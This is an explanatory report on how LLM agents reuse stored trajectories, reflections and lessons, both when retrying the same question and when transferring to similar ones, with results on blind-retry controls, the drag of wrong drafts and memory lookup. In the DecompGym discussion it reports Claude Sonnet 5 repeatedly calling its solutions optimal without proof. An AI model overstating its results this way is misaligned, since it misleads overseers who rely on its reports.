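# Reusing an LLM agent's past solutions, rubrics and reflections as in-context examples: same-question retries and transfer from similar questions

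## What does it mean for an agent to reuse its own past work?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a few lines of code, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The run doesn't change the model, so if the agent is asked the same question the next day, it has no record of its earlier attempt and may repeat the same mistake.

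Reusing past work means saving something from one run and adding it to the text the model reads in a later run. The saved material may be the work itself or notes the model wrote about it, and the later run may be on the same question or a similar one.

Suppose an agent is asked whether a 20 mph speed limit, introduced in the invented town of Eastmere in January 2020, reduced road injuries. The agent searches the web, finds a council press release reporting 200 injuries in 2019 and 140 in 2020, and answers that the limit cut injuries by 30%. The arithmetic is right, but these figures don't show that the limit caused the fall. Pandemic lockdowns also reduced traffic in 2020, and injuries may have fallen just as much in towns that kept their existing speed limits.

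The trajectory is the full record of this attempt: the agent's reasoning, its searches, the pages they returned and the final answer. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\tau = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$, where $a_t$ is the model's output at turn $t$ and $o_t$ is what the tool returned, which is empty if the model called no tool.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

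A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it is given. An in-context example is reference material in the prompt that changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The idea became prominent with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Its experiments typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task before a new problem, and GPT-3 picked up the pattern without further training. This is learning only in a loose sense, since the improvement disappears once the examples are removed from the prompt.

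In symbols, if $x$ is the question and $C$ the material placed before it, the probability of an answer $y$ made up of pieces $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

$$p(y \mid C, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}).$$

Every piece of the answer depends on $C$, so the choice of $C$ matters. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured its effect in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*. With five different random sets of examples, GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when each came with the ten most similar stored questions and their answers, and 31% when each came with the ten least similar. A hundred questions is a small sample, but similar examples also beat random ones on full-sized test sets.

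GPT-3 also did more than copy the answers from similar examples. In a second film-review test, taking the majority verdict of the most similar stored reviews gave 50.2% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. GPT-3 reached 92% when it was given examples chosen by the same measure of similarity.

In those experiments, Liu and colleagues drew their examples from datasets with correct answers attached, but an agent's own past work isn't guaranteed to be correct. The faulty Eastmere answer looks just as finished as a sound one.

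### Storing notes and finding them again

A memory bank stores past material and indexes it so that software can look up entries for a new prompt. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides the bank's operation into formation (turning what happened in a run into candidate entries), evolution (merging entries, resolving conflicts and discarding entries that are no longer useful) and retrieval (fetching entries for the task at hand). Some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve again during the run.

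When a question repeats, the agent can retrieve its past work by exact match, using the question itself as the key. When a question is new, the agent has to find similar old ones, usually with an embedding model, a neural network that converts a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The lookup then works as follows.

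1. When an entry goes into the bank, the embedding model converts its question into a vector $v$, which the bank keeps alongside the notes.
2. When a new question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector $u$.
3. Software compares $u$ with every stored $v$, often by the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a value near 0 means little in common.
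4. The notes belonging to the $k$ highest scores go into the prompt.

Step 3 compares questions and ignores the content of the notes, although a designer could instead index the notes or a summary of the situation. According to AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*, Amazon's cloud service indexes records of past interactions by the user's intent, and the more general reflections by use case. Unless the designer sets a minimum score, the search returns the $k$ nearest entries even when nothing in the bank is relevant.

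### Two modes: the same question again, or a similar one

An agent can retrieve what the bank holds from its earlier attempt at the same question (within-episode retrieval) or from attempts at similar questions (cross-episode retrieval). These terms follow Li and colleagues, whose system does both.

Shen, Shen and Yao (2026), in *CoMem*, provide a convenient notation. Let $p_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, and let $r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}$ be the notes from the first $k-1$ attempts at question $x$. A retry is then

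$$y_k \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x,\ r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}),$$

where the sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its answer at random from the distribution on the right. For a new question the notes come from the bank $B$:

$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x,\ \mathrm{Retrieve}(B, x)).$$

Here $\mathrm{Retrieve}(B, x)$ stands for the stored notes on the questions most similar to $x$. An agent can use both kinds at once, and Shen and colleagues also write down this combined case, in which the agent retries with its own earlier notes and experience retrieved from other tasks. The weights $\theta$ are the same in every case, and only the text to the right of the bar changes.

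The no-memory baseline, $p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x)$, is the same agent attempting the same task without retrieved notes. Retries also need a resampling control, a second attempt without notes, to separate the value of the notes from the benefit of trying again. Answers are random draws, so a second draw may succeed where the first failed. For example, an agent that answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time, and gets one independent retry whenever it fails, will end up with 64% correct (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) without having learned anything. Cross-episode retrieval can also cause negative transfer, where experience from one task worsens performance on another.

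As used above, an "episode" covers everything the agent does on one question, including any further full attempts, but many papers count each run as a separate episode. *WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits ReAct, a design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with better "within-episode" control, meaning that it adjusts to tool results during a single run. In that paper's terms, anything carried from one run to another is "cross-episode".

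*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention. The paper is about meta-RL, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that teaches a model to improve from its own earlier attempts as well as to solve each task. In its "cross-episode" training, the agent gets up to three tries at one puzzle, each from the same starting position, which this report calls within-episode. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also uses "cross-episode" for repeated trials of one task. Readers comparing results across papers should therefore ignore the label and check whether the question stayed the same.

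### What goes into the bank

The Eastmere attempt could leave behind any of five kinds of entry.

| Stored form | What it contains | The Eastmere entry |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | Every step of the attempt, in order | The search terms, the text of the press release, the reasoning that accepted it, the final answer |
| Finished solution | The end product alone | "Yes. Injuries fell from 200 to 140, a drop of 30%." |
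| Reflection with takeaways | The model's account of what went well or badly and what to do next time, including short portable lessons (the takeaways) | "The answer relied on one press release and ignored the lockdowns. Find injury counts for neighbouring towns." Takeaway: "Before crediting a policy with a change, check places that did not adopt it." |
| Rubric | Criteria that a good answer or process should meet, including faults to avoid | "Gives figures for a comparison town. Allows for lower traffic in 2020. Does not treat a before-and-after drop as proof." |
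| Merged lessons | General rules drawn from several attempts | "When asked whether a policy worked, look for a comparison group and for other events in the same period. (From four attempts.)" |

Hu and colleagues sort such material by how far it is removed from the original events. Trajectories and solutions are "case-based" memory, close to a plain record. Insights and workflows (ordered routines for a type of task) are "strategy-based". Their survey also includes "skill-based" memory, which covers programs and tool interfaces that the agent can run directly, whereas the forms in the table only influence what the model writes next.

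Rubrics can cause confusion because they have more than one use. A model can write a rubric before it starts, as a plan, or afterwards, as advice for next time. Rubrics written afterwards are called reflection rubrics, and they are the kind that belongs in a memory bank. A rubric can also guide marking by an LLM judge, a language model that scores attempts or reflections, usually against listed criteria. The same sentence about comparison towns could appear in all three kinds of rubric, which differ in who reads them and when.

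The last row of the table requires an extra step called consolidation, which rewrites several past attempts into general lessons, rules or workflows that replace the originals or are stored alongside them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that IBM ships in its products. One reason to consolidate is to remove duplicates. If five different tasks each reveal that a service returns its results one page at a time, the agent would record that lesson five times, and the copies would fill the lookup's few slots.

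For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, their pipeline extracted 290 short lessons from 147 trajectories. It then grouped near-duplicates by embedding and had a language model merge two lessons only if following one meant following the other. This left 191 guidelines, each with a count of the lessons it came from. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, so about half of the lessons had no duplicate. The other 47 guidelines combine the remaining 146 lessons.

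Now suppose that the Eastmere question comes back. The agent finds its earlier reflection in the prompt, above the question, and this time looks for neighbouring towns. Injuries there fell by 28% with no new speed limit. The second answer reports that most of the drop would probably have happened anyway and that the limit's own effect, if any, was small. Every detail of the reflection applied, because the question was the same. (A mistaken reflection would have applied just as directly. Had the agent wrongly concluded that the council's figures were false, it might have spent the second attempt trying to disprove them.)

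Suppose instead that someone asks whether a low-emission zone opened in 2020 made the air cleaner in Northwick, another invented town. The bank has nothing on Northwick, but the embedding lookup returns the Eastmere notes because both questions are about whether a local traffic measure worked. The takeaway about comparing places and the warning about lockdowns still apply, but the advice to find injury counts doesn't. The notes also leave out the weather, which affects air quality but didn't come up in the road injury question. The agent has to work out which lessons apply to the new case and add what the notes are missing.

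### Where the two modes came from

Retrying with self-written notes goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Its agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure the model writes a reflection to read on the next try. The memory serves a single task and usually holds only one to three reflections, to fit the limited prompts of the time. A few months later, *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea across tasks. Its agent practises with Reflexion-style retries, then attempts each unseen task once with two aids in its prompt, the successful trajectories from the most similar practice tasks and a list of general insights. A language model maintains that list by adding, editing and voting on entries. Each insight starts with a score of two and is removed at zero, because some lessons may come from attempts that succeeded despite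 poor choices. Commercial agent platforms now also write reflections across episodes. AWS, which defines an episode as a completed part of a session, generates them from a customer's past interactions. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a feature, still in research preview, that reads up to 100 past sessions and produces a reorganised set of notes.

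## Does an agent do better when it retries a question with notes from its last attempt?

Notes should help most when an agent retries the same question, because every detail in them could still apply. In the Reflexion loop, the agent attempts the question and gets feedback. If it failed, it writes a reflection and tries again with all its reflections so far in the prompt, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

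The feedback an agent gets limits what it can usefully write in a reflection. If it sees a true outcome, such as the result of running its program against tests, it knows for certain whether it failed and may also learn which input caused the failure. An LLM judge can be mistaken, and may then end the loop on a wrong answer or send a correct one back for changes. Its explanation can also put a false diagnosis into the notes. With no feedback, the agent has only its own trajectory to go on. That may be enough if a tool returned an error message, but none appeared in the Eastmere example, so the agent would have had little reason to try again.

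### What a second try is worth without notes

Some retries succeed by chance, so retrying with notes has to be compared with a control that resamples without them. The two conditions must otherwise be identical, with the same failed first attempts, the same number of further attempts and the same signal to stop.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy questions, which the agent solves with probability 0.9, and hard ones, which it solves with probability 0.1. A single try scores 50% on average. If the agent retries each failure once without notes, it solves 99% of the easy questions (1 − 0.1²) and 19% of the hard ones (1 − 0.9²), an average of 59%. If retrying with notes scores 65%, the notes add 6 points, not the 15 that a comparison with the single try would suggest.

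The correction can differ from 9 points because it depends on how likely the agent is to solve each question. A question with success probability $p$ gains $p(1-p)$ from one blind retry, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If the agent solved every question with probability 0.5, a single try would again score 50%, but a blind retry would raise the score to 75%, and the same 65% would mean the notes had hurt performance. Researchers can't work out the correction from the first-try score, so they have to run the control.

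In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small code model with 1.5 billion weights solved 56.6% of 378 short programming problems on the first try. With up to eight retries, each showing the model its failed program and the test output, it solved 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. It solved 74.9% when it had up to eight retries from the original prompt alone.

### How a failed attempt shapes the next one

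To find out which part of the feedback did the damage, Verma compared four kinds of retry on three sizes of the same model.

| What the retry prompt adds to the question | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a bare notice that it was incorrect | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the real test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
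| The same, with an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The real test output added nothing measurable to the bare notice at any model size. The harm came from showing the model its own failed program. Between 33% and 68% of those retries reproduced a nearly identical program, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. Adding two solved programs from other problems made no measurable difference, so a longer prompt wasn't the cause. The harm shrank as the model's first attempts got better, and the differences at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a preregistered experiment on even smaller code models, partly agrees with these results. Neither the model's own nearly correct code nor a trace of the program running helped more than a content-free text of the same shape, although task-relevant content seemed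 to help overall.

Larger reasoning models can also carry an old error into a new answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two question-answering benchmarks, a code-reasoning test and a number puzzle. For each task, they collected wrong solutions from the three strongest open-weight models (ones anyone can download), keeping only questions that those models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Every model then answered with a clean prompt, and again with one or two of the wrong solutions added and an instruction to check them first.

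On the mathematics problems, most open-weight models lost around 10 to 20 points, and on the other tasks they often lost more. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one mathematics set after seeing a single wrong solution. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on another. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8% on the first set with one wrong solution and fell to 95.0% with two. A few weak models improved slightly on one set. The mathematics sets had only 10 to 21 questions each after the selection, and the researchers didn't run the commercial models on the other tasks.

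The Game of 24 is a number puzzle in which a player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Models that had seen a wrong draft reused its structure even when they didn't copy it. Each expression can be drawn as a tree with numbers at the tips and operations at the branches, and tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. With 1, 2, 5 and 6, for example, a wrong draft might be (6 + 2) × (5 − 1), which makes 32. The expression (6 + 2) × (5 + 1) is one change away and also wrong, while the correct (6 − 2) × (5 + 1) is two changes away. By this measure, models' answers were significantly closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they started from a clean prompt.

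Even when the model was told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy its answer, accuracy fell well below that of the clean prompt on every task reported except general-knowledge questions. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues also looked only at runs in which the model had itself correctly judged the draft wrong, which should make the results look better. On these runs, NVIDIA's Nemotron models recovered and sometimes beat their clean-prompt scores, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. A likely reason is that labeling the draft as wrong changes how the model rates it but leaves its steps in the prompt, where they still influence every word of the new answer.

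The researchers tried three remedies, which were only partly successful. One had the model revise the draft before using it, and another had it plan an approach from scratch and then keep only the useful steps of the draft. On graduate-level science questions, the second method raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored with a clean prompt, but revision raised it only to 33.3%. Some results beat the clean prompt and others fell well short, and both methods at least doubled the computation. The third remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to reuse drafts it judged correct and start afresh after drafts it judged wrong. On one mathematics set, its score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the clean-prompt score of 51.9%, and on another it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

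Most of these drafts came from other models, but the effect also appeared when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers. Its accuracy fell over the rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers rose.

Agents face the same problem with tool calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a call that they have just seen fail. Replacing the record of that call with the record of a different failed call made the model about 900,000 times less likely to write the original one, a drop of 13.7 nats in log-probability. Seeing the exact text of the call made the model more likely to write it again, even with an error message attached.

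### What makes a reflection useful

A reflection can describe a failed attempt without reproducing it, which should weaken the agent's tendency to copy that attempt. In Verma's experiment, asking for an explanation first reduced the number of near-identical programs by roughly a third, even though the failed code stayed in the prompt. To help, the reflection must also contain something that a fresh attempt would lack.

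*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) explains in theory why knowing which step went wrong is more useful than knowing only that an attempt failed. A failed attempt rules out one complete line of reasoning, while an identified mistake rules out every line that shares the same steps up to and including the mistake. If a solution takes ten steps with two options at each, there are 1,024 possible solutions. Knowing only that one failed eliminates that one, whereas a reflection that correctly identifies its third step as the mistake eliminates all 128 that start with the same three steps.

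Models often get this diagnosis wrong. *BenchTrace* (2026) separately tests whether a model can detect an error, locate it and explain its cause, and finds that wrong explanations account for the largest share of bad reflections. *MAR* (2025) gives an example from a programming test, where a function misleadingly named "double_the_difference" had to add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference of the elements. It followed this advice in its second attempt and moved further from the task.

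Such mistakes can persist through many retries. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines 16 environments where Reflexion agents had become stuck. None of the agents' 121 reflections mentioned the correct target object. In two environments, the agent needed seven or eight attempts with its memory but only one without it.

Giving an agent reflections from unrelated problems also hurts its performance. *SRPO* (2026) compares 200 pairs of matched and mismatched reflections. Depending on the type of information, 78% to 91% of the matched reflections contained information relevant to the problem, compared with 8% to 15% of the mismatched ones. The mismatched reflections led to worse performance even though they had the same format, so a reflection's content matters as well as its presence.

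Even a sensible reflection may add little if the agent has already written something similar. Shen and colleagues note that reflections tend to restate one explanation because the model that failed also writes them. Their remedy, CoMem, draws other explanations from past problems. The model first attempts each training problem up to three times. The system saves the failures that the model later repaired, along with the repairs, and those it never repaired. A fine-tuned copy of the model then reads one example of each kind alongside a new problem and writes "failure hypotheses", guesses about how an attempt is likely to go wrong. The agent gets one set of hypotheses before its first attempt and a different set, usually based on other past cases, before each retry.

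With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, CoMem scored 59.7% on programming problems and 85.6% on questions that require several facts, while Reflexion scored 50.4% and 73.3%. CoMem also gets a second round of attempts that Reflexion lacks. DoT-Bank, an earlier method with the same second round, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 53.9% and 73.5%. ParamMem, which trains a model to write guidance without reading past cases, came closer to CoMem at 56.4% and 83.5%, and beat it on the multi-fact questions when both used a smaller model. CoMem's hypotheses overlapped less in wording than those of an untrained model. None of these comparisons includes a blind retry, in which the agent tries again without notes. The single-try score on the multi-fact questions was 43.1%, so Reflexion's apparent gain of 30 points combines the effects of its notes and its further attempts.

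### Retrying without being told the outcome

Outside a benchmark there is often no answer key, so the agent may have to judge its own work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without giving any method the correct answers. The control generated the same number of tokens (pieces of text) in independent attempts and took the most common answer.

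Reflexion never retried with the smallest model, because the model judged its own answer correct on all 300 questions. Mirzaei therefore added a version that always reflects and retries three times. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this version scored 5.5 points below the control on school-level problems and 10.1 points below on competition problems. Forced retries can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In 36 comparisons covering seven methods, no method did reliably better than taking the most common answer, and in ten the method did reliably worse.

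Agents that act in the world face another difficulty, because they may be unable to undo their actions. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) includes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent completes software tasks by typing commands that change the files on a simulated machine. The researchers could start a fresh machine but couldn't return to the middle of an earlier run. The agent made five complete attempts at each of the 89 tasks and never learned whether an attempt had succeeded. With reflections, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 23.6% to 25.8%. The agent solved eight tasks that it hadn't solved without reflections and failed six that it had, a difference well within chance.

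Agents that only read from a database can return to an earlier point, which let Li and Tao also test Monte Carlo tree search. This method explores several next steps from a saved state and uses a scoring model to choose among them. With tree search, reflections produced statistically significant gains on two of three benchmarks, raising the share of questions solved from 49.0% to 60.8% and from 23.2% to 34.8%. With five separate attempts, the gains weren't significant. Li and Tao suggest that the scoring model filters out steps recommended by bad reflections. That is plausible, but with reflections, tree search solved only one more question than five separate attempts on each of those two benchmarks (31 versus 30 of 51, and 24 versus 23 of 69).

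Notes can also shorten runs without improving accuracy. When the same agents stored plain facts, such as which tables a database contained, they skipped the steps for finding those facts on later attempts. Runs became 19% to 26% shorter on the database and knowledge-graph tasks, and accuracy didn't measurably change.

The clearest success without outcome feedback comes from robotics. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot directly from camera images. After each attempt at a task, the model rewrote a note of up to 32 kilobytes on how to do the task, tell when it was complete, and recover from errors. The objects, background or layout could change between attempts, so the test falls between repeating a question and facing a similar one. The model had only one attempt at each scene, with or without the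 notes, so extra tries can't explain the difference.

On four high-precision tasks with ten scenes each, the notes raised the success rate from 15.0% to 47.5%. Much of the gain came from inserting a peg, where successes rose from one to nine out of ten, while the success rate for threading a nut didn't improve.

Yao and colleagues then withheld the outcome of each attempt on eight tasks with 20 scenes each. Success over the whole run fell from 73.8% to 65.0%, while success on the high-precision tasks stayed at 52.5%. In the final five scenes of each of four tasks with changing layouts, the robot succeeded 35% of the time without the evolving notes, 80% with notes written without outcome feedback, and 95% with notes written with that feedback. These percentages come from only 20 scenes per condition, but the gap is large. A robot's cameras often show whether an object has reached the right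 place, so the trajectory contains much of the missing feedback, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gives no such sign.

### The case for notes and the case against

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for reflection with current models. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as choosing where to open warehouses. Each program had to come within 1% of the best possible result and use a prescribed method, which an LLM judge checked by reading the code. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One retry with a reflection fixed 94 of these, compared with 67 for one blind retry.

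Success depended largely on the quality of the feedback. After the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, 41 of the 44 next attempts with reflections succeeded, compared with 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the result wasn't good enough.

*The Compliance Trap* (2026) suggests that good notes could help far more than this. On 231 long tasks, a second attempt raised one model's success rate by only 2.6 points without memory, but by 31.2 points with memory that the researchers classed as helpful. A failing agent may not be able to write such helpful notes for itself.

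One argument against using notes is that blind retries take less effort and can eventually fix almost as many failures. In DecompGym, ten attempts without notes fixed 110 of the 119 failures, compared with 117 for reflection. Much of reflection's early lead came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which kept describing its solutions as optimal without proving it. If those programs count as successes, the lead after one retry shrinks from 27 to 8. The blind agent never saw the judge's explanation, and the reflecting agent also received its previous code, so the experiment can't show whether writing a reflection is better than passing on the explanation.

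In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of retrying with notes depends on the model. They gave three smaller models up to six attempts at short web tasks (MiniWoB) and at finding products in a simulated shop (WebShop). The first attempt was the same in both conditions.

| Test | Retry without notes | Retry with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Ye and colleagues: 12 models, one retry | 94.7% | 97.4% |
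| The same, up to ten attempts | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| *The Compliance Trap*: Qwen3.5-27B, one retry, helpful notes | 25.1% | 53.7% |
| Bai and colleagues: WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |

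WebShop repeats the exact request on each attempt, while MiniWoB gives a new version of the same task. Two other ways of keeping notes also helped in some of these six settings and hurt in others. In one shopping task, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the blind agent tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

Differences in why attempts failed explain much of the disagreement between these studies. If an attempt failed by bad luck, a fresh attempt without notes has a good chance of success and isn't influenced by the old mistake. If the model would make the same mistake every time, its chance of success $p$ is close to zero and fresh attempts achieve almost nothing. On one DecompGym problem, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same unproven claim in all ten blind attempts, and a single reflection based on the judge's explanation corrected it. However, an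 agent usually can't tell whether it failed by bad luck or made a mistake it would repeat.

One option is to show an agent its reflections on only some retries. Bai and colleagues tried this with an older model, GPT-4o mini, on 134 simulated household tasks. Agents that saw their reflections on every retry solved 76.1%, those that never saw them solved 74.6%, and those that saw them with a probability of 75% solved 81.3%. Agents that always saw them solved 15 tasks that those without them missed, but failed 13 that those without them solved. On 100 factual questions, agents that always saw their reflections ended one point behind those that never did.

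The researchers then had a language model plan the remaining attempts. After each failure, their system, VEX², lists possible approaches, divides the remaining attempts among them and recommends one to try next. When an attempt to buy a particular shade of make-up failed with five tries left, VEX² assigned three to a different product, two to rechecking the options on the original one, and none to repeating the same purchase. The next attempt chose the same shade on a different product and succeeded. VEX² beat blind retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could have been due to chance.

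## When do lessons from similar questions carry over?

An agent retrying a question can use notes from its earlier attempts at that question. For a new question, software has to choose notes from other questions based only on some measure of similarity, usually before the agent has taken a step. Relevant notes can save the agent from rediscovering how a tool works, but a poor choice can cause negative transfer, where the agent does worse than it would with no notes.

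### What the lookup compares

The usual lookup compares question embeddings, so it finds the Eastmere notes for the Northwick question. It would probably miss a note from a question about whether a reading scheme raised a school's test scores, even though that note might contain the same advice about comparison groups.

The agent can instead search by what it intends to do. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a plan of four or five sentences and embed it. A plan for the Northwick question might include "compare with towns that have no zone", which is closer to the note about the school.

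A search for examples at every step can use what the agent has found so far, while a plan written at the start is a guess about what the task will involve. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested step-by-step search in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, using the agent's latest thought as the search query. For example, an agent about to log in to a payment app would see how an earlier attempt logged in.

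Designers also have to decide how many entries to return. Returning more makes it more likely that one is useful, but also adds material that could mislead the agent. In *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the number hardly mattered within the range tested. GPT-4o mini solved 56.7% of 134 simulated household tasks when the lookup returned two past attempts, and 58.2% when it returned four or eight.

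### Past attempts as worked examples

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps for email, payments, music and other everyday uses. They first had a GPT-4o agent build a bank of examples by attempting 147 practice tasks over several rounds, using tasks it had already solved as examples for the rest. They kept only the attempts that passed the benchmark's tests, which left 141 trajectories. The agent then attempted 168 new tasks with different choices of examples in its prompt.

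| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved on repeated runs | Scenarios with all three versions solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, hand-written | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| Two random | 58.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
| The most similar one | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

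The lookup searches for two trajectories that together cover the new task, rather than the two that individually resemble it most. If a task involves reading messages and then making payments, two examples about messages would not show how to make the payments.

The selected pair beat the fixed example by 20.8 points on reliability (solving the same task on repeated runs) and by 23.2 points on robustness (solving all three versions of a scenario). These gaps overstate the value of similarity, because the fixed example was a single trajectory written by a person. The selected pair beat two random trajectories of the agent's own by 15.5 points on reliability and 19.7 on robustness.

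Choosing similar examples mainly made the agent more consistent and had less effect on the share of tasks it solved. Two random trajectories raised that share by 23.8 points over no examples, and choosing similar ones added another 6.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing how any AppWorld task gets done, such as how to find an app's documentation or log in.

The benefit was smaller on 417 harder tasks, which included apps that none of the stored trajectories used. The agent solved 38.7% of these tasks with the selected pair and 33.6% with the fixed example.

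Whole trajectories use many tokens because the model rereads them at every step. Each extra trajectory added roughly 100,000 tokens per task, and going from one to two raised the average cost by 40%. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried short snippets. At each step, the lookup finds up to two stored thoughts that closely match the agent's current thought. It adds the matching steps, and the step that followed each, to the end of the prompt, then removes them once the agent has chosen its next action.

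Snippets generally helped and required very few extra resources, but they didn't help an agent that already had the best pair of trajectories. That agent solved 65.8% of the ordinary tasks with or without snippets, and its score on the harder tasks fell from 38.7% to 38.2% with them. Snippets look more useful as a lightweight substitute for whole trajectories than as an addition to them.

### What moves between different kinds of work

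AppWorld's practice and test tasks mostly share the same apps. Kim and colleagues set a harder test by using only notes from benchmarks other than the one the agent was attempting. They used six coding benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to repairing large software projects and reproducing scientific results. The lookup returned three notes for each task. With or without notes, a task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three runs.

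GPT-5 mini's average score rose from 52.3% to 56.0% when the notes were general insights, and to only 53.4% when they were raw trajectories. With insights, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.8.

The researchers had GPT-5 classify how the notes had contributed on tasks that the agent failed without them and solved with them. Specific algorithms and solution strategies accounted for only 5.5% of these cases. Most of the rest involved ways of working, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes, respecting the required output format, and writing a quick test when no official one was available.

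In one example, the agent had to fix a problem in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Without notes, it added an error message in one file and failed. The lookup then retrieved a note from a set of programming puzzles. The note contained nothing about Django but recommended checking fixes with short, self-contained tests. The agent followed this advice, edited a different file and succeeded.

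This classification may overstate how much the notes helped. Some tasks would have changed from failure to success on a second set of runs even without the notes, and a model asked to explain each success will probably find something in the notes to credit. The 5.5% figure depends on this classification, but the average gain does not.

Notes written by other models helped less. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5 mini averaged 51.5% per run without notes, 54.3% with its own, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 51.8% with DeepSeek's. Scores generally rose as the researchers enlarged the bank and drew on more benchmarks, so more varied notes seemed to help.

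The notes closest in subject didn't give the best results either. On the same three benchmarks, with three runs allowed per task, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks without notes. ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons, reached 60.1% with 97 notes from the benchmark under test. Agent KB, which collects experience from many agents, reached 61.3% with 5,899 notes, mostly about general reasoning. The 431 notes from other coding benchmarks gave the highest score, 63.0%. The three systems differ in more than where their notes came from, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of origin, but it gives no reason to restrict a bank to one type of task.

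Qiu and colleagues separated two kinds of novelty. LifeMem groups past attempts by their workflow, meaning the order of the work, and has a language model write a general skill for each group. The agent then receives similar attempts and the skills from their groups.

In one test, agents that had practised answering questions from Wikipedia had to use the same tools to check whether claims were true. In the other, agents that had practised customer service for a shop had to do it for an airline.

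| Test and model | No memory | Similar attempts only (Synapse) | LifeMem, skills only | LifeMem, skills and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, GPT-4o mini | 40% | 38% | 47% | 49% |
| Claims, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Airline, GPT-4o mini | 32% | 26% | 38% | 38% |
| Airline, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 40% | 42% | 44% |

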